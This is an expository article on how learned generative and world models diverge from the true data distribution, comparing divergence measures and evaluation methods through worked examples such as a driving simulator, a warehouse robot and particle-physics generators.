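# The errors of learned generative and world models, and the safety guarantees they allow

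## The true distribution, the learned one and the ways they can differ

A generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from examples and then produces new examples of the same kind, such as text, images, traffic scenes or simulated particle collisions. A world model is a related model that predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action. Engineers use world models to train or test robots and cars without sending them out. For either kind of model, the true distribution, p, gives the real probability of each outcome. The model distribution, q, gives the probability that the trained model assigns to that outcome, or the share of its samples in which the outcome occurs.

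Developers cannot observe p directly. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the field, describes the task, they have a finite set of samples from p and adjust the network to make some measure of the discrepancy between p and q as small as they can. In practice some discrepancy always remains. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026), a review for physicists, lists the usual causes: a network that cannot express the shape of the data, too few examples, training that stops short of the optimum, and limited numerical precision. It adds that a generative network has no built-in diagnostic for what it has missed, whereas the shortcomings of a classical simulation can often be traced to an explicit assumption.

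On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who had run into the street from behind a parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). The child had minor injuries, and Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6. Companies rehearse such events in simulation, and Waymo (2026) has announced a generative world model for this purpose. Engineers can ask it for scenes as unusual as a tornado or an elephant in the road. But a model that can produce a scene on request may not produce it as often as it happens in real driving, and Waymo makes no claim about rates in its announcement. The rate hardly matters for testing how well the car brakes once a child is in the road, but it matters a great deal for estimating how many children a fleet will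 hit in a year.

In an invented example, a child runs out on one in 100,000 real drives past a school, but on only one in a million simulated drives. Then p is 0.00001, q is 0.000001, and the density ratio p/q is 10. Even if the simulator gets everything else about the scene right, anyone who uses it to estimate the collision rate must multiply the result by ten. On all the other drives the ratio is about 0.99999. In total, the simulator puts nine millionths of its probability in the wrong place, and comparing ordinary drives would not reveal the error.

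For continuous quantities, such as the distance at which the child appears, p(x) and q(x) are densities (probability per metre, say), and the ratio works the same way. It is above 1 where the model assigns too little probability and below 1 where it assigns too much. Since p and q must each add up to 1, a shortage in one place means an excess somewhere else. The excess may be easy to overlook, because a model can spread it thinly over a million ordinary outcomes.

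### How the main kinds of model learn

The model's family determines whether a tester can evaluate q(x) directly or can only estimate it by drawing samples and counting.

The large language models behind chatbots are mostly autoregressive, which means they generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and predict each token from all the earlier ones. Maximum-likelihood training raises the probability of the token that came next in a large body of text, which amounts to minimising the forward KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) over real outcomes. The probability of one exact text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so testers can compute it exactly. But an event such as "the reply contains instructions for a burglary" covers too many wordings to add up, so testers estimate its probability by sampling. They also have to check which q they are measuring, because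 many systems cut off the least likely tokens when they generate, which rules out some texts that have a nonzero probability under the network itself.

A normalizing flow turns random numbers from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian (the bell curve), into data by a chain of reversible steps. One can therefore run a real data point x backwards to the noise f(x) from which it would have come, look up the Gaussian density g there, and correct for how far the steps stretch or squeeze the space around it:

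q(x) = g(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|

This density can be computed exactly, and training maximises it on the data. But every layer must be reversible, which limits the distributions a flow can represent well.

Diffusion models learn to undo noise. Developers add Gaussian noise to real examples in stages, and the network learns the score, which is the direction in which the density rises fastest at each noise level. Generation starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps until the result resembles data. A deterministic version of this reverse process, the probability-flow equation, lets a tester compute a density by tracking how it changes along the way. But *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that the random and deterministic samplers agree only if the learned score is exact, and that the density calculation needs further numerical approximations. The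 probability that a tester computes may therefore belong to a slightly different q from the one that produced the samples. Diefenbacher and colleagues count diffusion models among those with an exact likelihood in principle, while *The Principles of Diffusion Models* files them under "bound or approximation", which is the more cautious label for a safety claim. Variational autoencoders, which compress data into a short code and learn to reconstruct it, fall under the same label because their training maximises a lower bound on the log probability.

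A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns noise into samples, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real ones. The procedure never computes a density, so one can draw samples from a GAN but cannot read off their probability density. A good enough classifier can still estimate the ratio between the real and generated densities from samples of each, and *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (2016) proposed this kind of comparison as a general way to train models that have no likelihood.

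A world model is defined more by what it does than by its architecture. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes one as a learned function from a state and an action to the next state and reward, often in a compressed latent space rather than raw camera images. Another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), applies the term only to systems whose predictions respond to the action, which excludes those that merely generate plausible video. Developers train world models on recorded sequences of what the situation was, what the machine or driver did, and what followed. The network can come from any of the families above, and the family determines whether it yields probabilities. The model in *One Life to Learn* (2025) gives a distribution over the next observation that one can both evaluate and sample. For world models, p and q both depend on the action, so a model may be accurate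 for everything drivers normally do and badly wrong about a swerve that no driver in the data attempted.

### Four kinds of error and a mirror image

Real data tend to come in clusters, which statisticians call modes, such as dry roads and snowy roads, or adults and children. A model drops a mode when it gives a whole cluster no probability or far too little. The density ratio is then huge over that region and close to 1 elsewhere. A simulator with this fault might include adult pedestrians but no children. GANs are prone to dropping modes, and *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) explains why maximum-likelihood models should be less so. Likelihood is a product over the training examples, so a single near-zero factor makes the whole product close to zero. The paper also says that such training guarantees full coverage, which seems too strong. Likelihood penalizes a model only for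 dropping clusters that appear in the training data, and the penalty is small if the cluster is very small. If a kind of event makes up one example in ten million and the model gives it a hundredth of its proper probability, the average log-likelihood falls by about 0.0000005.

A model with a thinned tail has the right general shape but gives too little probability to rare or extreme outcomes. These outcomes are individually unlikely but may be fairly common together (an elephant is unlikely on any given drive, but something unusual is not). The ratio of the true density to the model's grows as outcomes get rarer. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, and the model's curve has the right centre but nine tenths of the right spread. The ratio is 0.9 at the centre, 2.6 at three standard deviations, 17 at five and 61 at six, and it keeps rising without limit. A tester who checked the model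 only out to two standard deviations would see a mild discrepancy and no sign of the much larger ones further out.

When q(x) is exactly 0 for something that can happen, the ratio of its true probability to q(x) is infinite. In *How to understand limitations of generative networks*, Das, Favaro and colleagues (2024) show this with simulated jets (sprays of particles from a collision). They delete every jet above a certain mass from one copy of the data and treat that copy as the output of a faulty model. If the deleted jets made up a fraction ε of the total, the ratio is infinite for those jets and 1 − ε for the rest. Each sample from such a model looks fine, so drawing more samples won't reveal the gap unless they are compared with real data. If a model instead gives a hazard too little probability, but not zero, and the ratio is known, one can recover the right rate by counting each simulated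 case ten or a hundred times over, as the ratio requires. This correction is impossible when the model never produces the hazard.

Infinite ratios are also awkward to estimate. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, avoid them by using 2p/(p+q), which always lies between 0 and 2. This ratio is 1.82 where the model's probability is a tenth of the true one, 1.98 where it is a hundredth, and 2 where it is zero. The bounded ratio is easier to estimate, but it gives similar scores to the cases a safety tester would most like to distinguish.

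A small smooth perturbation shifts or blurs outcomes slightly. For example, the simulated child steps out 20 centimetres further along the kerb, or the edge of the parked car is a little soft. This error is defined by the short distance that outcomes move, and the density ratio can be a poor guide to it. If the model shifts everything by a small amount δ, then q(x) = p(x − δ), and the logarithm of the ratio is roughly δ times the slope of log p. The ratio stays near 1 where the real density changes gently, but the same shift gives an enormous ratio where the density changes very steeply. *Kicking it Off(-shell) with Direct Diffusion* (2023) observes this at the steep lower end of a momentum distribution. Blurring flattens peaks, so the ratio is above 1 at the top of a peak and below 1 some way down its sides. Blurring can also push too much probability into a tail.

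Even small perturbations can be harmful. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, give the example of a roundabout where one car is circling and another is about to enter. In the simulator, the distances between the two cars follow a slightly different distribution from the real one. Crashes sit at the extreme low end of that distribution, so the simulator understates how often they happen and makes the car being tested look safer than it is. For illustration, if the gap followed a bell curve and a crash lay five standard deviations below the average, widening every gap by a tenth of a standard deviation would remove about 40 per cent of the crashes.

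A model can also assign probability to outcomes that cannot happen, such as the simulated child walking through the parked car. Here q(x) is positive and p(x) is 0, so the ratio is 0. Xu and colleagues call this error "model hallucination", and *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) calls it "mode inventing". The latter paper scores invention as a loss of precision and omission as a loss of recall. Flows tend to invent because a smooth transformation cannot split one cloud of noise into two separate clusters, so it leaves a thin bridge of probability between them. Averaging can also cause this error. A network that minimises squared error learns the mean of the possible outcomes, which is how *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains the blurry images of variational autoencoders. With images, averaging usually causes only blur, but if some drivers pass an obstacle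 on the left and others on the right, the mean of their paths runs into it.

### Predictor and actor

How much any of these errors matters depends on how people use the model. Some models serve as predictors. An engineer, for example, uses one to estimate how likely a danger is and acts on the estimate. Other models serve as actors, and their samples are carried out as actions. A car performs the manoeuvre that a learned driving policy has sampled, or a computer runs the command that a language model has written.

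A predictor is dangerous when it gives a real hazard too little probability, so that p/q is large on the hazard. An actor is dangerous when it gives a harmful act too much probability, so that p/q is small on the act (here p describes the people or the policy that the model learned to imitate). For example, a model of human driving might have dropped the mode "runs a red light". In a simulator this error could be fatal, because a car trained there never meets a driver who runs a red light and has no reason to look out for one. If the same model drives a car, the error is harmless or even welcome. A model that invents a mode in which drivers accelerate towards pedestrians kills people if it drives a car, whereas as a predictor it raises false alarms and makes the car being tested too timid, which mostly wastes time.

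Applying the rule requires care over what counts as a harmful act. A driving policy that has dropped emergency braking is dangerous, although leaving out a behaviour can seem safe for an actor. Because probabilities add up to 1, any probability the model takes from braking must go to other behaviour in the same situation, most of it some form of not braking. The policy therefore gives too much probability to harmful acts. This excess is visible when p and q are compared situation by situation, as in a world model, instead of over all driving at once.

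A model that matches the true distribution perfectly is not necessarily safe as an actor. Human drivers crash about once in a million miles, a figure Yan and colleagues use to show how rare the events a simulator must get right are. An exact copy of those drivers would have a density ratio of 1 everywhere and crash at the same rate, which is the target for a simulator. In Yan and colleagues' simulator, a learned network drives all the background traffic. Because its training data come overwhelmingly from uneventful driving, its behaviour in dangerous moments can be inaccurate and produce too many crashes. They add a second network that steers vehicles out of most of these conflicts, but they deliberately let some through, with a probability calibrated to real crash statistics, whereas an engineer who put the same driving network into a real car would want to prevent them all.

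## Which errors each distance counts as large

A distance between p and q reduces all the density ratios to one number. How the distance weights the ratios determines which errors make that number large, so the same model can have an error near zero by one distance and an infinite error by another. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows this.

A warehouse robot is supposed to stop at a line. In reality it stops on the line with probability 0.60, 1 metre past it with probability 0.30, 5 metres past it with probability 0.099 and 6 metres past it with probability 0.001. At 5 metres it blocks an aisle, and at 6 metres it hits a shelf. Four models of the robot each make one error:

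- Model (a) nearly drops a mode. It gives the stop at 5 metres a probability of 0.001, and the excess goes to 0 and 1 metre in proportion, which raises them to about 0.665 and 0.333.
- Model (b) thins the tail. It gives the collision at 6 metres a probability of 0.0001, a tenth of the true value.
- Model (c) rules the collision out by giving it a probability of zero.
- Model (d) has all four probabilities right but puts every stop 1 centimetre too far along, at 0.01, 1.01, 5.01 and 6.01 metres.

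In (b) and (c) the excess goes to the other three outcomes in proportion.

### The formulas

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event A:

TV(p, q) = max |p(A) − q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum weights all outcomes equally, so a gap of 0.001 counts the same for a common outcome as for a rare one. For model (a), the event with the largest gap is "stops at 5 metres", and the total variation is that gap, 0.099 − 0.001 = 0.098.

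Forward KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio over real outcomes:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

For model (a), the stop at 5 metres contributes 0.099 × ln 99, or 0.455. The model makes the stops at 0 and 1 metre too likely, and these subtract 0.093, leaving 0.36.

Reverse KL averages the logarithm of the inverse ratio over the model's own outcomes:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

Model (a) hardly ever produces a stop at 5 metres, so that outcome has little weight in the average. Nearly all of the reverse KL of 0.099 comes from the 11 per cent excess at 0 and 1 metre.

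Rényi divergence has an adjustable order, α. It averages a power of the density ratio over real outcomes and then takes a logarithm:

D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ p(x) (p(x)/q(x))^(α−1)

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) shows that the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises. At order 1 it equals the forward KL, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio p/q. For model (b) it is 0.0014 at order 1, 0.008 at order 2, 0.60 at order 5, 1.5 at order 10 and 2.3 (ln 10) in the limit. By order 4 the collision, which has a probability of one in a thousand, contributes about as much to the sum as everything else the robot does.

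Wasserstein distance treats q as a pile of probability that somebody has to rearrange into p. It averages the distance moved, under the cheapest plan for moving it:

W(p, q) = min E|X − Y|

Here X follows p, Y follows q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. On a line, W is also the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. For model (a), those functions differ by 0.065 over the first metre and by 0.098 over the next four, so W is 0.46 metres. The model's average overshoot is too low by the same amount, at 0.34 metres instead of the true 0.80.

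Papers scale these distances differently. Van Erven and Harremoës leave out the ½ in total variation, so their values are twice as large. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) divides the Rényi divergence by an extra factor of α.

| Distance | (a) mode at 5 m nearly dropped | (b) collision ten times too rare | (c) collision ruled out | (d) everything 1 cm off |
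|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.098 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Forward KL | 0.36 | 0.0014 | infinite | infinite |
| Reverse KL | 0.099 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | infinite |
| Largest p/q | 99 | 10 | infinite | infinite |
| Wasserstein | 0.46 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

### Reading the rows

Total variation takes its maximum value for an error of one centimetre, and a value a thousand times smaller for a model that rules out the collision. It also barely separates a model that makes the collision ten times too rare from one that makes it impossible. Total variation measures how much probability is in the wrong place and disregards how unevenly the error is spread. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, illustrate this with ten outcomes that should be equally likely. One faulty distribution gives 0.6 to a single outcome and 0.1 to each of four others, and another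 gives 0.2 to each of five. Both have a total variation of 0.5 from the even distribution, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693.

The forward KL is infinite for model (c), which is useful for testing collision forecasts, but it is only 0.0014 for model (b). It averages the log ratio over all stops, so a tenfold error in the probability of an event that happens once in a thousand stops adds very little. Birrell and colleagues point out that KL fixes only the mean of the log ratio, while rare events depend on all of its moments. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, prove that even a very small forward KL allows the true tail to be much heavier than the model's. If the model's chance of exceeding x falls off exponentially, then for any KL limit above zero, some true distribution within that limit has a tail that falls off only like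 1/x², which gives it an infinite variance. A limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 excludes such extremes. At order 2, if the model's tail falls off like 1/x⁴, the true tail could still fall off roughly like 1/x², but it could not be much heavier.

Of the two KL directions, only reverse KL is finite for model (c), and it is tiny. Model (c) is the true distribution with the collisions removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the divergence of such a distribution from the original is −ln of the probability that remains, here −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. The value is the same at every Rényi order, so raising the order doesn't increase the divergence as long as q comes first.

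The largest p/q is the only entry for model (b) that looks like a warning, because it doesn't average. This is also a weakness, because it would be infinite for a model that left out a harmless event with a probability of one in a billion, and it is infinite for the one-centimetre displacement.

Only Wasserstein distance gives the displacement a small value. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, a 2026 primer, explains that KL and total variation ignore the geometry of the space, so misplaced probability counts the same whether it lands a centimetre or a kilometre away. But Wasserstein distance still counts the displacement as about twice as large an error as ruling out the collision, because moving all of the probability by 1 centimetre takes more work than moving a thousandth of it by a few metres. A rare outcome adds much to the distance only if it is very far away. *Quantitative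 bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an extreme example, in which an outcome at position n has probability 1/n and everything else is at 0. If a model leaves that outcome out, the total variation shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. This is useful when the position stands for a cost, since Wasserstein distance limits the error in the expected cost, but when the position is just a place, being far away does not make an outcome dangerous.

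An engineer's ranking of the four models would depend on their use. For forecasting collisions, (c) is the worst model and (b) the second worst, while (a) is harmless because it gives the collision exactly its true probability. Yet every row of the table gives (a) a larger error than (b). For forecasting blocked aisles, (a) is the only bad model, and Wasserstein distance is the only one of the five distances that ranks it as the worst. If p instead describes human operators steering the robot, and a model trained to imitate them takes over the controls, (c) is the safest of the four because it never hits the shelf, although its forward KL is infinite. The ratio to check for a model that acts is q/p, which is at most 1.001 for (c).

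Even a small displacement can make a model miss crashes, as in the roundabout example. If the shelf stood exactly 6 metres past the line and the model put every stop 1 centimetre short, it would never predict a collision, just like model (c).

### How resolution changes the figures

Model (d) gets infinite values because its four stops never coincide exactly with the real ones. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), which proposed training GANs with the Wasserstein distance, argues that the same thing can happen with images. Real images probably occupy a very thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and a generator's images occupy another. The paper's simplest example is two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. The Wasserstein distance between them is θ, which shrinks smoothly as the segments approach each other. But for any θ above zero, total variation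 is 1 and both KL divergences are infinite, so they give a training procedure no indication of which way to move.

The usual remedy is to add noise. If both the true stops and the model's are blurred with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 10 centimetres, the forward KL of model (d) falls from infinity to 0.005 and its total variation from 1 to 0.04. The KL of model (c) also becomes finite, at about 0.044, because the blurred stop at 5 metres now has a very small probability density at 6. Model (a) stays at about 0.36 and (b) at about 0.0014. A reported KL therefore means little without the resolution at which it was computed. Adding noise can also mean that the model being scored differs from the one people use. Arjovsky and colleagues cite a model whose likelihood was best with noise of about 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is a lot of noise, and they point out that researchers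 leave it out of the sample images in their papers.

A small KL divergence in either direction implies a small total variation, because 2·TV² is at most the KL. In a bounded space, a small total variation in turn implies a small Wasserstein distance, because W is at most TV times the largest possible distance between two points. Model (d) shows that these implications do not hold in reverse. The guarantee these inequalities give about a particular dangerous event depends on how likely that event is under the model.

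### Covering and seeking

Researchers often say that forward KL makes a model cover all the modes of the true distribution, whereas reverse KL makes it concentrate on one and drop the rest. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) traces the rule to work by Minka in 2005. The rule follows from how the terms of each formula behave as q(x) approaches zero. The forward KL term, p ln(p/q), grows without limit wherever p is positive, so the model must put some probability everywhere that real outcomes occur. The reverse KL term, q ln(q/p), shrinks to zero, so leaving out an outcome adds almost nothing to the divergence directly. Reverse KL instead heavily penalizes putting probability where p is close to zero.

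The difference between forward and reverse KL is easiest to see when the model is too simple for the data. *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024) fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two equal clusters, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best fit by forward KL matches the mean and variance of the data (*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization*, 2021), so it is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3. About 90 per cent of its samples land well outside both clusters. The best fit by reverse KL reproduces one cluster almost exactly and misses the other. The wide curve has a forward KL of 2.7 and a reverse KL of about 179, while the narrow curve has a forward KL of about 900 and a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69.

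That last figure is an example of a general result in *CoDMD*, a 2026 paper on fast video generation. If a distribution consists of separate clusters and a model can reproduce only one of them, the reverse KL is −ln of that cluster's share. Choosing the largest cluster therefore gives the lowest reverse KL, and the formula has no term for the individual clusters left out. For the warehouse robot, a model that never overshoots by more than 1 metre would have a reverse KL of −ln 0.9, or 0.105. This is only slightly more than the 0.099 of model (a), even though it omits the blocked aisle and the collision entirely.

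*Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) reports a suggestion that reverse KL may suit developers who care more about sample quality than coverage. Giving up coverage for quality would usually be a bad choice for a model that predicts hazards, but it can be a good one for a model that chooses actions, provided that the mode it learns is safe.

### Where the rule fails

Both KL divergences are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A model flexible enough to represent the truth therefore has the same optimum under either, and at that optimum it neither averages modes nor drops them. Much of the recent argument about this concerns distillation, in which a small student model is trained to imitate a large teacher, whose distribution serves as p. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out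 that the usual picture assumes the student's distribution is a single bell curve. A language model instead gives every token in its vocabulary its own probability. They prove that if those probabilities can vary freely, training with either KL converges only when the student matches the teacher. In their toy experiments, both KLs produced a match after 200 to 250 passes.

Real students don't have that freedom, because they have fewer parameters than the teacher and must use them for every context. Wu and colleagues also trained theirs for only 10 to 20 passes over the data. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) says that the equivalence needs enough capacity and exact optimisation, conditions that rarely hold in practice. So Wu and colleagues' claim that covering and seeking do not occur in language-model distillation seems too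 strong. Their benchmark results are mixed. A small GPT-2 student scored higher with forward KL on one of three test sets and with reverse KL on the other two, while a TinyLLaMA student scored higher with reverse KL on all three. In October 2026, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* still described the properties of divergence minimisation in language models as "not yet well understood".

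Optimisation can make the rule hold again even when the model is flexible. For a model with freely adjustable probabilities, Wu and colleagues derive the gradient for each outcome's logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. It is q − p under forward KL and q·(ln(q/p) − KL(q‖p)) under reverse KL. For the stop at 5 metres in model (a), these are −0.098 and −0.0047, so the gradient that restores the missing probability is about twenty times as large under forward KL. If the model's probability for that stop had fallen to one in a million, the forward KL gradient would be more than 8,000 times as large. Reverse KL has the correct optimum, but training may stop long before the model reaches it.

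Training with reverse KL also depends on the starting point. If a student starts with too much probability on unlikely words, reverse KL corrects the excess early, which is why Wu and colleagues find that it fits the tail of the teacher's distribution first, while forward KL starts with the common words. With simple models, reverse KL can also settle on the wrong mode. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows that fitting a single bell curve to two clusters produces two separate local minima, so gradient descent may end on the smaller cluster if it starts nearby. Adding noise to both distributions weakens this mode-seeking. *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* finds that with enough noise the clusters merge, and the reverse KL between the noisy versions favours a model that covers both.

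The rule also misleads people when a KL term is only part of what they optimise. In reinforcement learning, developers often reward a language model for good answers and add a KL penalty to keep it close to the original model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that with the usual reverse KL penalty, the optimum is the original distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.001, if one answer's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Two answers with equal reward keep their original odds, so one that began 99 times rarer stays 99 times rarer. Forward KL leads to a different optimum, which can be just as concentrated.

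*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the reward objective and describes the KL penalty as only counteracting it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), by contrast, presents other divergences as a neglected remedy. Both views could be partly right, since GX-Chen and colleagues describe the optimum, and a different penalty may still preserve variety in a model that never reaches it.

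Maximum-likelihood training minimises forward KL only in the limit of unlimited data, as Arjovsky and colleagues note. On a finite sample, it cannot penalise a model for leaving out an event that the sample lacks. There is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 recorded stops of the warehouse robot include no collision. The best fit to such a record gives a collision zero probability, which is the error of model (c). Its true forward KL is infinite, even though the training method is supposed to cover every mode. Many data sets are smaller. Birrell and colleagues work with the failure times of 124 lithium-ion batteries, and a sample of that size would miss a one-in-a-thousand failure 88 per cent of the time. A neural network would usually spread a little probability from the outcomes in its training data to others nearby, so it would rarely give the missing event a probability of exactly zero. But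 that probability would depend on how the network happens to smooth, since the data contain no example of the event.

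## Measuring the error of a trained model

The distances for the warehouse robot are exact because the example supplies both distributions. Someone testing a trained model has only a finite set of real examples held out of training, as many of the model's samples as there is time to draw and, for some families of model, the value of q(x). Methods differ in which of these they use, and so in what they can reveal, but every method can make a bad model look good.

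### Held-out log-likelihood

If the model supplies q(x), the standard test is to average ln q(x) over the held-out real examples. The result measures forward KL up to a constant:

average of ln q(x) = −KL(p‖q) − H(p)

Here H(p) is the entropy of the real data, the average of −ln p(x). Nobody knows H(p) for photographs or traffic, so a single score doesn't show how far a model is from the real distribution. But the difference between two models' scores on the same data estimates the difference between their KL divergences.

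Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, show how little the score may reveal about a model's samples. Take an excellent model with density g(x) and a useless one with density n(x) that produces white noise, and mix them so that only 1 per cent of samples come from the good model:

q(x) = 0.01·g(x) + 0.99·n(x)

The noise term is never negative, so q(x) is at least 0.01·g(x), and therefore

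ln q(x) ≥ ln g(x) − ln 100

On every data point, the mixture scores at most 4.61 nats below the good model (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), even though 99% of its samples are noise. A loss of that size would be obvious for the warehouse robot, where model (a) has a KL of only 0.36. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images, the scores of different models can differ by thousands of nats. Spread over the 3,072 numbers in such an image, 4.61 nats is only 0.0015 nats per number.

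If the good component is the true distribution, p/q is at most 100 everywhere, so the model gives some probability to everything that can happen. But a simulator of this kind would still produce every hazard about 100 times too rarely, and a robot that carried out samples from such a model would behave randomly 99 per cent of the time.

The same mixture can be nearly perfect at completing a real example. Given a real x, its prediction of some further quantity y puts this weight on the good model:

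α = σ(ln g(x) − ln n(x) − ln 99)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When x has many dimensions, the good model's advantage in explaining it dwarfs ln 99, so α is practically 1. A world model that starts from a real situation works in this way, so for a single prediction its likelihood may be a better guide than the samples it would produce from nothing.

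A model can also produce very good samples and have a very poor score. Theis and colleagues give the example of a lookup table that returns stored training images with imperceptible noise added. The images look real, but the table's density is close to zero at any real image it does not contain. If the table replaces the white noise in the mixture, the samples look convincing 99 per cent of the time and the score still drops by no more than 4.61 nats. A tester can therefore infer little about the likelihood from the quality of the samples, or the reverse.

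Pixel values are whole numbers, so a model of continuous densities can get an arbitrarily high score by concentrating density on them. The usual remedy is to add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every value, which makes the score a lower bound on the log-likelihood of a corresponding discrete model. Some researchers who lack q(x) have approximated it with a Parzen window estimate, which places a small Gaussian on each of about 10,000 samples. Theis and colleagues advise against this. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, a crude model built from cluster centres scored 313 nats, higher than the 243 nats scored by samples from the true distribution.

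### A classifier that separates real from generated samples

To estimate the density ratio with a classifier, the tester mixes equal numbers of real and generated samples and trains a network to output C(x), the probability that x is real. Near any point x, the number of real samples is proportional to p(x) and the number of generated ones to q(x), so the best possible output is the real share:

C(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

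Solving for the ratio gives

p(x)/q(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x))

For the child who runs out one tenth as often in simulation as in reality, a perfect classifier would output 10/11, or about 0.91. The bounded ratio of Xu and colleagues is twice the classifier's output, C(x).

Das and colleagues call the estimated ratio a weight and use the whole distribution of weights to diagnose particle-physics generators. They look for large weights among the real examples, because the cases a generator underproduces are scarce in its own samples, and for small weights among the generated examples, where the cases it overproduces are more common. Earlier studies mostly reduced the classifier's output to one number, often the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random real sample above a random generated one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than guessing.

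In their jet example, the AUC was 0.495, close to chance, even though the faulty "generator" lacked every jet above a certain mass. The distribution of weights, however, had a sharp peak near 1 and a tail of larger weights that contained only real jets, and selecting weights above 1.05 picked out the missing heavy jets. The correct weight for those jets is infinite, but the learned weights on the plot stay below 2, so the classifier located the error but gave almost no indication of how severe it was.

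With real generators, the weights tend to form clusters that a physicist can interpret. Das and colleagues tested a normalizing flow that simulates particle showers in a three-layer detector, and compared it with a conventional simulation. For photons, one cluster of weights above 1.6 consisted of faint showers that leave no energy in the last layer. Weights below 0.6 belonged to almost identical showers with a single active cell in that layer. The generator was activating one cell when it should have activated none, probably because of noise that the researchers add during training. Another cluster of large weights contained showers that start late, which photons can produce because they must first turn into an electron and a positron. The AUC for photons was 0.543, which indicates only that the generator has some error.

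They also tested generators of collisions that produce a Z boson and up to three jets. An older version had blurred the peak in the Z boson's mass, and the weights were about 1.5 on the peak and 0.6 to 0.8 on its shoulders. A newer version got the peak right but produced too few pairs of close jets, and some of its pairs were closer than any in the true data. At least 95 per cent of the events with weights below 0.06 had such a pair. The weights also revealed an error in the mass of the third jet, which physicists don't usually check for this kind of network.

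A Bayesian version of this generator, which estimates its own uncertainty, caught only some of the errors. Its error bars were wide enough to cover the faults in the third jet, which Das and colleagues attributed to too little training data, but too narrow to cover the missing close jets. A generator's estimated uncertainty can evidently be small for a feature it never learned.

### Why rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate

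The classifier learns a ratio of counts. If n real and m generated samples fall in some region, the relative error of the ratio is roughly √(1/n + 1/m). With ten million real and ten million simulated drives, the child would run out in about 100 real drives and 10 simulated ones, so the estimated ratio of 10 would be uncertain by about a third. With 100,000 of each, there would be about one real case and, nine times out of ten, no simulated case. Simulating more drives is easy, but it reduces only the 1/m term, so a single real case leaves an error of about 100 per cent however many drives are simulated.

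Estimates of the largest ratios are the least accurate, because a large ratio means that few generated samples fall in the region. A network can do somewhat better than raw counts by using data from similar outcomes. But this relies on the ratio changing smoothly, and smoothing is also why the heavy jets received a modest weight instead of an infinite one.

Das and colleagues check the weights in two ways that any tester can copy. First, among samples with similar weights, the ratio of real to generated samples should match the weight, so there should be two real samples for every generated one where the weight is near 2. Second, they trained a classifier on two sets from the same simulation, for which every weight should be 1. After 150 passes through the data, the weights had spread widely, though the AUC on test data had stayed at 0.5. By comparing real data with real data in this way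 before testing a model, a tester can see how large a weight can arise from noise alone.

### Scores that compare two sets of samples

Papers on image generation mostly report scores that need neither q(x) nor a new classifier. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the score compares the cloud of real points with the cloud of generated ones. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which fits a Gaussian to each cloud and computes

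FID = |μ_p − μ_q|² + Tr(Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_pΣ_q)^½)

where μ is the mean of a cloud, Σ its covariance matrix and Tr the sum of a matrix's diagonal. This is a squared Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians, in the version that averages squared distances.

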